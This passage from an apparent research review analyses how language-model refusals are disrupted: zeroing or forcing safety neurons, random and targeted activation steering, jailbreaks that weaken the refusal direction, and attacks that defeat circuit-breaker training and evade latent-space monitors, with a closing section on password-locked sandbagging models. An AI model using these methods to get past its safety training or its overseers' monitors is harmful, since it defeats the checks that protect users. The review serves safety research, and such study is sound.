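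This changed the format of 80% of the replies to 520 harmful requests, but it rarely produced harmful help. The researchers sorted the full replies into formulaic refusals, warnings without compliance, unclear replies and harmful compliance. In 296 cases, a formulaic refusal turned into a warning that the act was illegal or unethical, and in another 96 it turned into an unclear reply. Only three replies counted as harmful compliance, and all three contained disclaimers.

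The true number may be somewhat higher, because some of the unclear replies began the requested article or story before changing course. But it would have to be far higher to resemble the results from forcing one neuron.

The same paper reports that zeroing these 50 neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance. This smaller test used the prompts from which the researchers had identified the neurons, and generated only 60 tokens per reply. It recorded whether each refusal became compliance, with no separate category for warnings, and its description doesn't define compliance. A reply that opened by saying hacking is illegal could have counted as compliance simply because it lacked the usual refusal wording. That would reconcile the two results, since warnings were by far the most common new reply in the larger test.

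Liu and colleagues conclude that safety training added a thin refusal template on top of a more robust tendency to warn about harm, which remained after they removed 500 neurons. How they chose neurons probably contributed to this finding. A neuron that directly raises the probability of "Sorry" as the first word is likely to affect wording, and nearly all of the 50 neurons were in the last fifth of the model's layers. Earlier layers may already have determined whether the model would help. Kazemi and colleagues, by contrast, searched only the first two-thirds of the layers.

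### Why the counts disagree

Both groups studied Qwen3-4B, so a difference between models can't explain their different results. Forcing one neuron produced a 98% attack success rate according to a language-model judge, and a safety classifier flagged 96% of the replies as unsafe. Zeroing 50 neurons produced harmful compliance in under 1% of replies. A lenient judge is unlikely to explain the gap, because the classifier also found unsafe content. The groups chose different neurons and changed them in different ways, which probably accounts for most of the gap.

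Whether changing one neuron can stop a refusal can depend on how the neuron is changed. Suppose a model refuses while a score is above 4, and ten neurons each add 1 to the score for a harmful request. Zeroing one neuron leaves a score of 9, so the model still refuses, and an attacker would have to zero six to bring the score down to 4. Forcing one neuron from 1 to −5 has the same effect. In general, forcing a neuron to −k times its usual value lowers the score as much as zeroing k + 1 equal neurons. With no limit on k, one neuron is always enough in a linear model. So even when an attack on one neuron succeeds, many neurons may normally contribute to the refusal.

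Real models can also compensate for missing neurons. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, studied this in ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They set each neuron to its average on safe prompts rather than to zero, because zero may itself be an unusual value. This tests what the model would do if the neuron responded as though the request were harmless.

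When the neurons that affect refusal are held at their average values, other neurons can take over. In one Qwen model, three rounds of searching, each with the neurons found so far held at their averages, found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. The first round found only 38–78% of the eventual total, depending on the model, so a single search would have missed many of the backups.

The final sets contained 48 to 130 units per model. Setting these units to their safe averages, which removes their ordinary contributions without using extreme values, reduced refusals of direct harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average. The reduction was 8 points in one model and 87 in another, whose set had only 48 units. In the seven models tested on MMLU, accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points.

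Li and colleagues also checked whether their edit stopped models from refusing or only removed the usual refusal phrases. They compared the fall in refusals counted by a language-model judge with the fall counted by phrase-matching. If a model kept refusing in new words, the phrase count would drop while the judge's count barely changed. Across the ten models, the judge's fall was 0.09 to 1.88 times the phrase-matching fall. The edit mostly removed stock phrases in models at the low end, much as Liu and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B, and made models at the high end comply.

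The table shows how differently the six studies define a unit, a change and a result.

| Study | What counts as one unit | Number of units | Change to each unit | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | A single weight | Just under 3% of weights | Set to zero | Nearly all replies lacked refusal phrases |
| Chen and colleagues | An MLP neuron | About 20,000 | Copied from a safer model | A less safe model gained most of the missing safety |
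| Wu and colleagues | One of the two sums feeding an MLP neuron | Under 0.6% in edited layers | Set to zero | Success rate rose to 77% |
| Li and colleagues | One such sum, or one attention output | 48–130 | Set to the average for safe prompts | Refusals fell by 43 points |
| Liu and colleagues | An MLP neuron | 50 | Set to zero | 3 of 520 replies were harmful |
| Kazemi and colleagues | An MLP neuron | 1 | Forced to an extreme value with the sign reversed | Success rate of 92% |

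Much of the drop from thousands of neurons to one came from allowing a larger change to each neuron, so the falling counts do not show that newer models keep refusal in fewer neurons. The sets of 48 to 130 neurons are probably the best evidence of how many neurons ordinary refusals rely on, because the researchers kept those neurons near their normal values and searched for backups. Even changing those neurons left many refusals intact in most of the models.

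When Li and colleagues paired harmful images with a neutral question, the same search found at most nine neurons per model, and disabling them had little consistent effect on new images. Disabling the neurons for harmful text reduced refusals of these images by 20 points on average. The models seem to have no comparably small set of neurons for visual harm and seem to partly reuse the ones for text.

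### Differences between model families

Liu and colleagues repeated their test on several model families, measuring how far zeroing 50 neurons reduced each model's preference for refusal words over acceptance words at the start of a reply. The preference fell by 61% in Qwen3-4B and by 39% in both Llama-3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. It did not fall in Gemma 2 9B, which they attribute to an extra normalisation step after each block.

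They also proposed a ratio for predicting these differences:

ratio = |what the last MLP block adds to the preference| / |the preference already in the residual stream|

If the stream entering the last layer carries a preference of 6 and the block adds 3, the ratio is 3/6, or 0.5. A high ratio means the model is still forming its preference in the last layer, where removing neurons can affect it. When the ratio is low, earlier layers have already determined most of the preference.

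Across 13 models, the ratio explained 81% of the variance in how much the preference fell. The fit has notable exceptions, such as Llama-3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, where the preference fell equally despite ratios of 0.62 and 0.20. The paper is also unclear about what the ratio includes. Its formula uses only the MLP block, but according to a later passage, the 81% figure reflects the last layer's total contribution, including some effects of attention, and an MLP-only version explained just 52%.

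Unit 42, the research group at the security company where the three researchers work, suggests that the ratio could serve as a fragility score for comparing models before release. But the ratio predicts a shift towards acceptance words, not harmful compliance, so it would need a different target first. Qwen3-4B's preference for refusal fell by well over half, yet the model gave harmful help in only three of 520 replies.

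A low score could also give false reassurance, because it covers only the neurons that one method selected. Gemma 2 9B looked immune to the removal of these neurons, but Wu and colleagues raised the attack success rate on the same model from 0% to about 42% by zeroing about 0.6% of its units.

### Features learned by sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also look for refusal in the features of sparse autoencoders, which Joad and colleagues used to compare categories of refusal. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector as

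h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's fixed direction, and each f is that feature's strength for the current token. A feature can therefore correspond to a concept that the model spreads over many neurons.

Kazemi and colleagues cite work by Lee, Breck and Arditi that used sparse autoencoders to find features earlier in the computation that cause refusal. They also cite research on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that found features for deception and dangerous content. Amplifying some of these features changed the model's behaviour.

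Joad and colleagues raised refusal rates with ten features per category, but ten features are not comparable with ten neurons. Removing the first feature subtracts f₁d₁ from the vector, so it can change every coordinate, just as directional ablation can. The number of features also depends on the dictionary, since one of another size might divide the same behaviour differently. These experiments help to show what refusal consists of, but provide little evidence about how few activations an attacker must change.

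### Did the neurons exist before safety training?

The neurons that control refusal seem to predate safety training. Kazemi and colleagues checked the base versions of four Qwen3 models, before safety training, and found that the neurons they had identified in the chat models already responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts. In three of the base models, the neuron reacted to the harmful words in the request. After safety training, it reacted strongly at the template tokens just before the reply, where the model is about to refuse or comply.

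The researchers also recorded which passages in a large collection of ordinary text activate these neurons. Several responded most strongly to sexual or age-restricted material, and one in Llama-3.1 70B responded to language about organised crime. The neurons may have first detected particular kinds of content and then been connected to refusal by safety training.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B by comparing the weights of the base and chat versions. Every weight change above their chosen threshold was in the attention blocks, not in the 50 neurons they had identified. Training may have altered which information reaches these neurons without substantially changing the neurons themselves, but the many changes below the threshold could still have mattered.

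Chen and colleagues provide weaker evidence. They made base models safer by overwriting some neurons' activations with those from a safety-trained copy, and concluded that neurons that affect safety are already common before safety training. But their training method could only rescale existing neurons, so it could not have created new ones.

None of these experiments shows that the neurons cause refusals in base models. A base model may also have learned something about refusing from its original training text. Qwen2.5-7B's base version already slightly favoured refusal words, and Liu and colleagues suggest that its developers had filtered the training data for safety. If safety training mostly connects refusal to a few existing detectors, that would help explain why refusal is so easy to disrupt. It would also give defenders a reason to try training methods that spread refusal over more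 neurons.

### Neurons as detectors of harmful prompts

A neuron that responds strongly to harmful requests can also be used to detect them with little compute. Kazemi and colleagues tested this on XSTest, which has 200 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which look harmful. They measured how often a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random safe one. The neuron in Llama-3.1 8B did so 96.9% of the time, almost matching the 97.5% of Llama Guard 3, a full classifier model of the same size as Llama-3.1 8B. The neurons in the other six models scored 85–91%.

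At its best threshold, the Llama neuron caught 95% of the harmful prompts, compared with 83% for Llama Guard, but it raised more false alarms. 85% of the prompts it flagged were harmful, compared with 95% for Llama Guard. Using the best threshold somewhat overstates the neuron's performance, since an operator would have to choose a threshold before seeing the prompts.

Chen and colleagues tackled the harder problem of predicting from the prompt whether the model's answer would be harmful. A classifier that used the activations of their safety neurons averaged 79.4% accuracy across test sets it had not trained on. Such a classifier could let an operator stop a harmful answer before the model starts writing it.

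A unit that accurately detects harmful requests need not influence refusal. In two studies, information about harm was spread widely through the models, but far fewer units had a measurable effect on how the models used it. Wei and colleagues found that more than half of the attention heads (the separate units within an attention block) in Llama-2 7B could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But for the same loss of general ability, removing the most accurate heads weakened safety less than removing the weights the researchers had selected. Li and colleagues used classifiers to pick out about 2,000 candidate units in each model, but causal tests of the highest-ranked ones confirmed no more than 130.

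This gives defenders some redundancy, because a detector can read many units and doesn't have to rely on the one an attacker would target. The redundancy helps mainly when the operator controls the model, since anyone with the weights can also switch off the detector.

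## Do random perturbations and text jailbreaks disturb the same mechanism?

Adding a large random vector to a model's activations sometimes makes the model answer harmful requests. Text jailbreaks, which disguise or reword a request, tend to weaken the refusal direction, and experiments that change this direction show that weakening it is part of how jailbreaks work. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test on random perturbations.

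### Steering in random directions

*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Falcon families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Without steering, the models refused all 100 JailbreakBench requests. The researchers added random vectors to the residual stream at one layer, on every token except special ones such as turn markers. The vectors were 0.25 to 2 times as long as the average activation vector at that layer. Each of these changes is large and alters practically every coordinate.

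The main test used random vectors small enough to barely affect general knowledge. In Llama-3.1 8B, the vectors were three-quarters as long as the average activation vector and lowered MMLU accuracy by less than 1%. The model complied with 4.6% of harmful requests, averaged over 1,000 vectors. Qwen2.5 7B complied with 3.8% when the vectors were half as long as its average activation vector. The paper's headline range is 1–13%, depending on the model and the request. In Llama, the rate was 13% for requests about fraud or deception but 0.1% for requests about sexual content.

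Longer vectors raised compliance in some models but not in others. On a single test request, Llama-3.1 8B's compliance rate rose to 18% when the vectors were twice the average activation length. Falcon3 7B's rate peaked at 3% with much shorter vectors, then fell with longer ones because the output turned into nonsense, which the judge counted as safe. In Llama, steering worked best in the middle layers and much less well in later ones.

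Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1 8B with 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features, because most people who steer a model have a harmless purpose. On the single test request, these features got past refusal 1–4 percentage points more often than random vectors of the same size at the same layer. Over all 100 requests, the features averaged 4.6%, the same as random vectors added at an earlier layer. The most effective feature, which represents verbs that express possibility, got past refusal on 35 of the 100 requests.

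Of the 1,000 features, 817 worked on at least one request. The paper gives two counts, 353 and 668, for features that worked on at least five. The lower count seems more likely, since random vectors had the same average success rate as the features and 387 of them worked on at least five requests. A feature that worked on one category of request often failed on others, so a developer could not reliably screen features by testing each on a few harmful prompts.

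A random vector is a poor attack compared with ablating the refusal direction, which suppresses most refusals. But even a small rate of harmful answers would be a serious side effect for an operator who only wants to change the model's style.

### Measuring sensitivity by likelihood

A success rate records only whether the reply changed category. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, also measured how far a perturbation moves a model away from its original reply. Given a prompt x and the model's unperturbed reply y, they compute the negative log-likelihood:

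L(x, y) = −Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here π is the probability that the model gives to each token of the reply, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. If a two-token refusal has token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, L is 0.33 (using natural logarithms). If a perturbation lowers them to 0.3 and 0.5, L rises to 1.90. Computing L doesn't require a judge or an example of a harmful answer, and L can show that a refusal is weakening before the model complies. But it can't distinguish compliance from nonsense or from a refusal worded differently, so the researchers also used a language model to judge the replies.

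They perturbed one layer at a time, using a random vector δ rescaled as follows:

δ′ = μ(h) + σ(h) × (δ − μ(δ)) / σ(δ)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a vector's entries. Rescaling gives δ′ the same mean and standard deviation as the activation vector h. The squared length of a vector with d entries is d(μ² + σ²), so δ′ also has the same length as h. Without the rescaling, the Llama models' output became gibberish.

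The perturbations raised L in all four models whose L the paper plots. The table shows success rates on 100 harmful requests for five of the 12 models tested.

| Model | No perturbation | Most vulnerable layer | At least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 12% | 47% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 43% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 18% | 42% | 92% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6% | 23% | 52% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 11% | 33% | 77% |

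The last column overstates how fragile the models are to a single perturbation. It counts a request as broken if the attack succeeded at any layer, which gives the attacker 28 to 80 attempts per request. The judge also agreed with human labels on only 79% of a sample of replies. If it wrongly marked 5% of replies as harmful, and its errors were independent, a model with 32 layers would appear to fail on 81% of requests without ever giving a harmful answer. The errors are probably not independent, but the 18% rate for an unperturbed Llama-3.1 8B suggests some of the successes are false.

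The middle column is more informative, though it too depends on picking the best layer after seeing the results. The rate also varied with the random vector. For Llama-3.1 8B at its most vulnerable layer, it was 42%, 56% and 65% across three random seeds.

The most vulnerable layer differed between models, and between the base and chat versions of the same model. But if perturbing one layer made a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, perturbing many other layers tended to have the same effect, which suggests that some requests start close to the point where the model would answer. Gu and colleagues then used these perturbations for adversarial training.

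### Random and targeted changes of equal size

A fair test of whether direction matters has to hold the size of the change fixed. Gu and colleagues came close by replacing the random vector with one of the same length, computed from the gradient of the model's loss on a harmful opening. At the most vulnerable layer, the success rate rose from 45% to 74% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 41% to 82% in Llama-3.1 8B. Direction therefore matters a great deal. (The printed formula has the sign that would make the harmful opening less likely, so either the formula or the description probably contains a slip.)

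Both vectors changed every coordinate, so this experiment does not show how a sparse change would compare. The linear model used earlier gives a rough expectation if we assume that the refusal score has 4,096 equal weights of 1/64 and that every perturbation has length L.

| Perturbation of length L | Typical change in the score |
|---|---|
| Random, all 4,096 coordinates | L/64, up or down |
| Targeted, one coordinate | L/64 down |
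| Targeted, nine coordinates | 3L/64 down |
| Targeted, all 4,096 coordinates | L down |

Even when refusal is spread evenly across coordinates, a targeted change to nine of them affects refusal three times as much as a random change of the same length to all of them. If the weights are uneven, the attacker can target the coordinates with the largest weights and have a greater effect. A random vector can therefore succeed only if it is long or the request was already close to the refusal boundary.

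The closest evidence is Cheng and colleagues' experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, where changing nine well-chosen coordinates suppressed far more refusals than changing nine random ones. The experiment matched the number of coordinates changed but not the length of the change. A complete test would compare sparse and dense changes, both random and targeted, all at the same length.

### What jailbreaks do to the refusal direction

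People who can only send text can't add vectors to a model's activations, but their words still change those activations. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, measured the effect of six kinds of jailbreak on 200 harmful requests. Two used automated search to find effective text, one had a second model rewrite the request repeatedly, and the other three used hand-written templates, persuasion and scrambled wording.

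The researchers computed the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the difference-in-means refusal direction, averaged across layers. All six kinds of jailbreak lowered this similarity in most cases, by up to 83%. The researchers made these measurements to motivate a defence that spreads refusal over several directions.

The cosine can fall even if the refusal component doesn't shrink. If the first axis is the refusal direction, the vector (3, 4, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 with it. When a long jailbreak adds unrelated content and produces (3, 4, 12), the cosine falls to 0.23, although the first entry remains 3. The cosine can still be a useful measure, because each block normalises the residual stream before processing it, so a component that stays the same size while the rest of the vector grows has less influence on later layers.

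The more important limitation is that these measurements are correlational. The jailbreaks may succeed because they weaken the signal along the refusal direction, or they may change how the model interprets the request, with the weaker signal as a side effect. A weaker signal is probably not enough on its own, since the success rates of the six kinds of jailbreak ranged from 0% to 23% in Llama-3 8B.

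### Changing the direction to test for cause

Researchers can test for cause by changing the direction themselves and checking whether the reply changes. The table compares the main results.

| Study | Model | Requests | Change to the refusal direction | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalson and Hong | Llama-2 7B | Plain | Removed throughout | 1% | 67% |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | Plain | Weakened in the last four layers | 1% | 4% |
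| Chang and colleagues | Twelve 1B models | Plain | Removed throughout | 22–30% | 80–98% |
| Chang and colleagues | Twelve 1B models | Jailbreaks | Removed throughout | 49% on average | 96% on average |
| Coalson and Hong | Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | Scrambled wording | Restored | 82% | 0% |

The small effect in the second row comes from *Furina* (Wu, Zhang and Gao, May 2026), which weakened the refusal direction in the last four layers of Llama-2 7B while the model wrote its reply. This reduced the highest measured activity along the direction from 0.57 to 0.19. *Furina* generated eight replies per request and counted a success if any was unsafe. The small effect does not show that the direction is unimportant, because removing it at every layer and token raised success to 67% in the same model. *Furina*'s edit was partial, and earlier layers may already have passed the refusal signal on in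 other forms.

Wu and colleagues also applied the edit to reworded requests, which are a mild kind of jailbreak. The strongest rewording alone lowered activity along the direction from 0.57 to 0.09 and succeeded 42% of the time. This left little activity for the edit to remove. Adding the edit lowered activity to 0.04, and the success rate stayed at 42%.

A milder rewording succeeded 19% of the time with the direction's activity still at 0.44, while plain requests succeeded only 4% of the time after the edit had lowered the activity to 0.19. This suggests that text jailbreaks do more than lower the direction's activity. The rewording may also have made the requests look less harmful, or weakened the direction at layers where it matters more.

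*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects. Its October study examined twelve models with 1 billion parameters each. They came from three pretraining runs on the same data, each followed by four separate safety-training runs that differed only in the order of the examples. Removing each model's refusal direction multiplied its compliance with plain harmful requests by 2.8 to 4.3. Every model exceeded the doubling that the researchers had set as their criterion.

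Removing a random direction changed compliance by at most 2.5 percentage points in the three models tested. This is compatible with the success of random steering, because steering changes the activations much more. An activation vector has almost no component along a random direction, so removing that component changes very little. In their main steering tests, Korznikov and colleagues added vectors at least half as long as the average activation vector.

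Removing the direction raised compliance with jailbreak prompts from 49% to 96%. Evidently, the jailbreaks had not switched the direction off completely, and it was still supporting many of the remaining refusals. The judge counted any reply that was not a refusal as compliance, even if it gave no useful help, and it misclassified many refusals of jailbreak prompts as compliance. The true starting rate was therefore well below 49%, but this error would not create such a large increase.

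Coalson and Hong ran the opposite test on a version of Gemma 2 9B with extra refusal training. Jailbreaks that scrambled a request's wording reduced activity along the refusal direction by 96% and succeeded 82% of the time. Restoring the direction during generation cut success to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%. Few studies make this comparison at equal magnitude, though this one covers only one model and one kind of jailbreak. Adding a refusal direction also makes models refuse harmless requests, so the restored direction might have blocked any request. Applying the same edit to scrambled harmless requests would show whether it restored the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones or forced it to refuse both.

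### Which jailbreaks work on which model

A stricter test is whether the refusal direction can explain why a particular jailbreak works on one model and fails on another. Chang and colleagues compared 150 models, built from 25 pretraining datasets with three pretraining runs per dataset and two separate safety-training runs per pretrained model. They measured how often each model complied with each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, then correlated these rates between pairs of models.

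Models from the same pretraining run had almost identical weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.81 between models from different runs on the same data, barely higher than the 0.78 between models trained on different data. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most effective on both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs. A jailbreak test on one model may therefore be weak evidence about a model from another run, even if both were trained in the same way.

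Jailbreak success varied partly with the size of a prompt's component along the refusal direction. In each of the twelve models, prompts with a smaller component succeeded more often, with correlations between −0.55 and −0.78. When a prompt's success differed between two models from different runs, it tended to succeed more often in the model where its component was smaller.

The researchers then tested whether the size of this component causes the differences. In one model, they added fixed amounts of the refusal direction to the activations in a late layer. Compliance with jailbreak prompts fell steadily from 74% at the most negative setting to 48% with nothing added and 21% at the most positive. A late edit can therefore change compliance, so the position of the edit alone may not explain the small effect that Wu and colleagues found.

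Next they gave one model the values measured in another. For each jailbreak prompt, they set the component along the first model's refusal direction to match its relative strength in a model from a different run. They defined the closure as

closure = (r_after − r_before) / (r_same run − r_before)

where r_before and r_after are the correlations between the two models' weaknesses before and after the edit, and r_same run is the correlation for models from the same run. If the edit raised a correlation from 0.82 to 0.90, and models from the same run correlated at 0.98, the closure would be 0.08/0.16, or 0.5.

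Across three pairs of models, the closure was 0.48, so one number per prompt accounted for about half of the difference in which jailbreaks worked. When the researchers assigned the same values to the wrong prompts, the models became less alike than before the edit. This is stronger causal evidence than a drop in cosine similarity, because the edit made the models more alike only when each prompt got its own value.

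The refusal directions from different runs were nearly orthogonal, with cosines between −0.02 and 0.03. Using another run's direction unchanged had almost no effect. Chang and colleagues used the two models' activations on ordinary and harmful instructions to find a rotation that aligned one model with the other. The rotated direction produced 90% of the effect of the model's own direction on average, and at least half the effect in 11 of the 12 models. The runs seem to have learned similar mechanisms along different axes, so a list of influential coordinates from one run would probably not transfer directly to another.

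### Do random perturbations work through the same direction?

Korznikov and colleagues compared the refusal direction with the 30 sparse-autoencoder features that jailbroke the most requests when used for steering. The average cosine similarity was 0.03, and among the seven features they list, some pointed slightly towards refusal and others slightly away. They conclude that these features do not jailbreak the model simply by opposing the refusal direction, and suggest that steering interferes with the nonlinear computation that produces refusals.

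The cosines describe the vector only at the point where it is added. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction can weaken an orthogonal one in later layers, and adding a vector might do the same. Normalisation is one simple way this could happen. Suppose an activation vector has length 1, and an experimenter adds a vector of length 0.75 at right angles to it. The sum has length 1.25, so normalisation shrinks every original component, including the one along the refusal direction, to 80% of its previous size. An added vector of length 2 would shrink them to 45%. A random perturbation could weaken refusal in this way without pointing against the refusal direction, although it would weaken all the other original components equally.

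Another experiment suggests that successful random vectors have something in common. Korznikov and colleagues averaged 20 random vectors that had each made a model comply with the same harmful request, rescaled the result and tested it on the other 99 requests. On average, compliance was four times as high as with ordinary random vectors. It rose from 5.7% to 63.4% in Falcon3 7B and roughly doubled to 50.4% in Llama-3.1 70B, but fell in Qwen2.5 32B.

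Averaging random vectors tends to cancel their differences and keep what they share. If each of the 20 has a component of 0.016 along some common direction, rescaling their average to length 1 raises that component to about 0.07. The shared direction might be the refusal direction, another direction that suppresses refusal, or something unrelated. Comparing the averaged vector with known refusal directions would be an easy first check.

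Gu and colleagues also combined random perturbations with a jailbreak that optimises a string of text. In Llama-3.1 8B, the share of requests broken at one or more layers was 14% with the text alone, 92% with the perturbations alone and 93% with both. They conclude that the two attacks combine strongly, but in four of the six models tested, the combination did worse than the perturbations alone. The tests may have used different reply lengths, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little evidence that the text attack added a separate weakness for the perturbations to exploit.

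Coalson and Hong's restoration test could settle the question more directly. An experimenter would add a random vector that makes a model comply, measure the refusal direction in later layers, and restore it to its usual strength. If this brought the refusals back, and adding an equally long random vector instead did not, random perturbations and jailbreaks would share at least that part of the mechanism.

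## Does representation rerouting make a model harder to perturb?

Most attacks on a model's activations prevent it from refusing, after which it can write a harmful answer as fluently as any other text. Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, trains a model so that its internal states change drastically when it processes harmful text. This usually stops it from continuing coherently, even when it doesn't refuse. In some models, this training makes removing a refusal direction far less effective. But attacks that adapt to the defended model still succeed, and nobody seems to have tested changes to only a few coordinates or neurons.

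### How the training works

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) train models on two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and harmful answers. For models that already refuse well, they remove the requests, because a request might trigger a refusal and the training needs the internal states that accompany harmful output. The retain set contains text that the model should process as before, including ordinary conversations, harmless questions that look harmful and, for Llama-3 8B, examples of refusals.

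At each training step, the same text passes through the original model and the model in training. Let h be the original model's activation vector at a given layer and token, and h′ the new one. Harmful text contributes a rerouting loss and retained text a retain loss:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h′))

retain loss = ‖h − h′‖₂

The rerouting loss is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, with negative values counted as zero. The retain loss is the L2 distance between them. The table shows both losses for an original vector h = (3, 4).

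| New vector h′ | Cosine with h | Rerouting loss, if the text is harmful | Retain loss, if the text is ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (6, 8) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.47 |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | 0 | 7.07 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 | 10 |

The rerouting loss depends only on the direction of the harmful state's vector, so doubling the vector's length doesn't reduce the loss. The loss reaches zero once the new vector is at right angles to the old one, and turning the vector further doesn't lower it. The loss also doesn't specify a particular new direction. Zou and colleagues tried giving every harmful state the same random target instead, but that training failed to converge.

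The balance between the losses shifts during training. At step t of T,

total loss = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

where α sets the overall scale. With α = 1, the weights are 1 and 0 at the start, 0.75 and 0.25 halfway through, and 0.5 each at the end. Early steps therefore concentrate on breaking the harmful states, while later steps also protect ordinary ones. Training adjusts only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and took 20 minutes on one GPU for each language model.

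### Why this differs from strengthening a refusal

Ordinary safety training makes a model more likely to refuse, but leaves it able to write the harmful answer if the refusal fails. Prefilling, an attack that supplies the first few words of a compliant answer, exploits this. Llama-3 8B answered 12.4% of harmful requests when Zou and colleagues sent them without an attack, and 84.9% when they prefilled the answer. After rerouting, prefilling succeeded 3.3% of the time.

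Rerouting changed the activations as intended. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the cosine similarity between the original and rerouted activations changed sharply at the targeted layers, before the model generated any text of its own. A defence that acts at this stage doesn't depend on how the attacker got past the refusal, so the training requires no examples of attacks.

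Representation rerouting requires the model to distinguish harmful text from ordinary text, since the same weights must change its internal states on harmful text and preserve them on ordinary text. An attacker who has suppressed refusal must also keep this implicit detector from triggering. The detector is therefore an extra obstacle for the attacker, but it may also be another weak point in the defense. It seems to depend on its training examples. When Zou and colleagues trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm, each model was most robust on categories close to the one it was trained on.

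### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested two rerouted models on requests from HarmBench. The table gives attack success rates for some of their attacks.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | Rerouted Mistral 7B | Llama-3 8B | Rerouted Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Optimised string of text | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Request rewritten repeatedly by another model | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
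| Optimised input vectors | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Steering at ten layers | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |

Representation rerouting did little harm to ordinary use. Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, fell by less than 0.1. The refusal rate on 500 harmless requests from real users rose from 2.0% to 3.4% in Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama.

Of these attacks, the steering attack most resembles the interventions that suppress refusal in undefended models. At each layer, it adds one vector that the researchers extracted from differences between harmful and harmless prompts. They report one steering strength for each model family, so an attacker who tuned the strength to the rerouted model might do better.

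### Stronger attacks on the input vectors

Schwinn and Geisler (2024) found in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the original test of optimised input vectors had been too weak. Their attack success rate was 100% on the same two models, up from 15.7% and 9.6% in the original test. Changing the optimiser and starting point raised the rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. The rest of the increase came from generating 20 replies per request during the attack and counting the attack as successful if any reply was harmful.

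That rule gives the attacker many chances, but judging errors probably don't explain the result. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 replies that the judge had marked as harmful and found one mistake, on a request that also drew truly harmful replies. They also checked 20 replies that the judge had marked as safe and found that three were harmful.

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, reached a 95% attack success rate on the rerouted Llama-3 8B with a stricter design. They optimised one set of 16 vectors on a collection of harmful requests, then added the same vectors to held-out requests. Kuratov and colleagues had shown that a single optimised vector can make a model reproduce over a thousand tokens of chosen text, so an attack tailored to one request might encode its answer. Vectors optimised on other requests can't encode the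 answers to new ones, so the rerouted model must still have been able to write the harmful answers itself.

Bailey and colleagues attribute their success to optimising for long harmful answers rather than a short agreeable opening. To investigate why rerouting failed, they trained several external monitors to recognise harmful activations in the rerouted model. The attack evaded many of them even though it wasn't optimised to, which suggests that it also kept the model's implicit detector from reacting. The evidence is indirect, and monitors that read the whole reply still caught most attacks, though with much lower harmfulness scores than usual. The same pattern appeared in a model with latent adversarial training, which trains models to withstand perturbed activations.

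Defenders of rerouting can correctly reply that these attacks need access to a model's internals and break undefended models too. Zou and colleagues had already called the attack unrealistically strong, and Schwinn and Geisler agree that it is unrealistic for proprietary models. Their version had a 100% success rate on three models without rerouting.

The first point is a good answer for a hosted model that accepts only text, where the relevant evidence is the success rate of text attacks. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) retested text attacks on the rerouted Llama-3 8B. Optimised strings succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with 27.7% on the original model, which supports the earlier finding. Requests that another model had repeatedly rewritten still succeeded 32.1% of the time, compared with 55.1% on the original. Zou and colleagues had reported 7.5% for that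 attack, so the protection against text may also be weaker than it first appeared.

For open-weight models, the first point matters little. The second point shows that the attack is very strong, but a defence should change the outcome, and rerouting did not. Rerouting might still make the attack take more time or resources, but neither re-evaluation measured this against an undefended model. The developer would also have to keep the original weights private, since an attacker who can download the undefended version has no reason to attack the rerouted one.

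### Fixed edits and hidden abilities

Optimising a perturbation against the defended model takes much more work than computing one edit from average activations and applying it to every prompt. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, August 2026) reported that rerouting can block the simpler kind of edit. The experiment used models trained to answer multiple-choice questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. It therefore concerns hidden abilities rather than refusals, but the interventions are similar.

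Their edit replaces an activation vector's component along a direction v of length 1 with a fixed value c:

h′ = h − (v·h)v + cv

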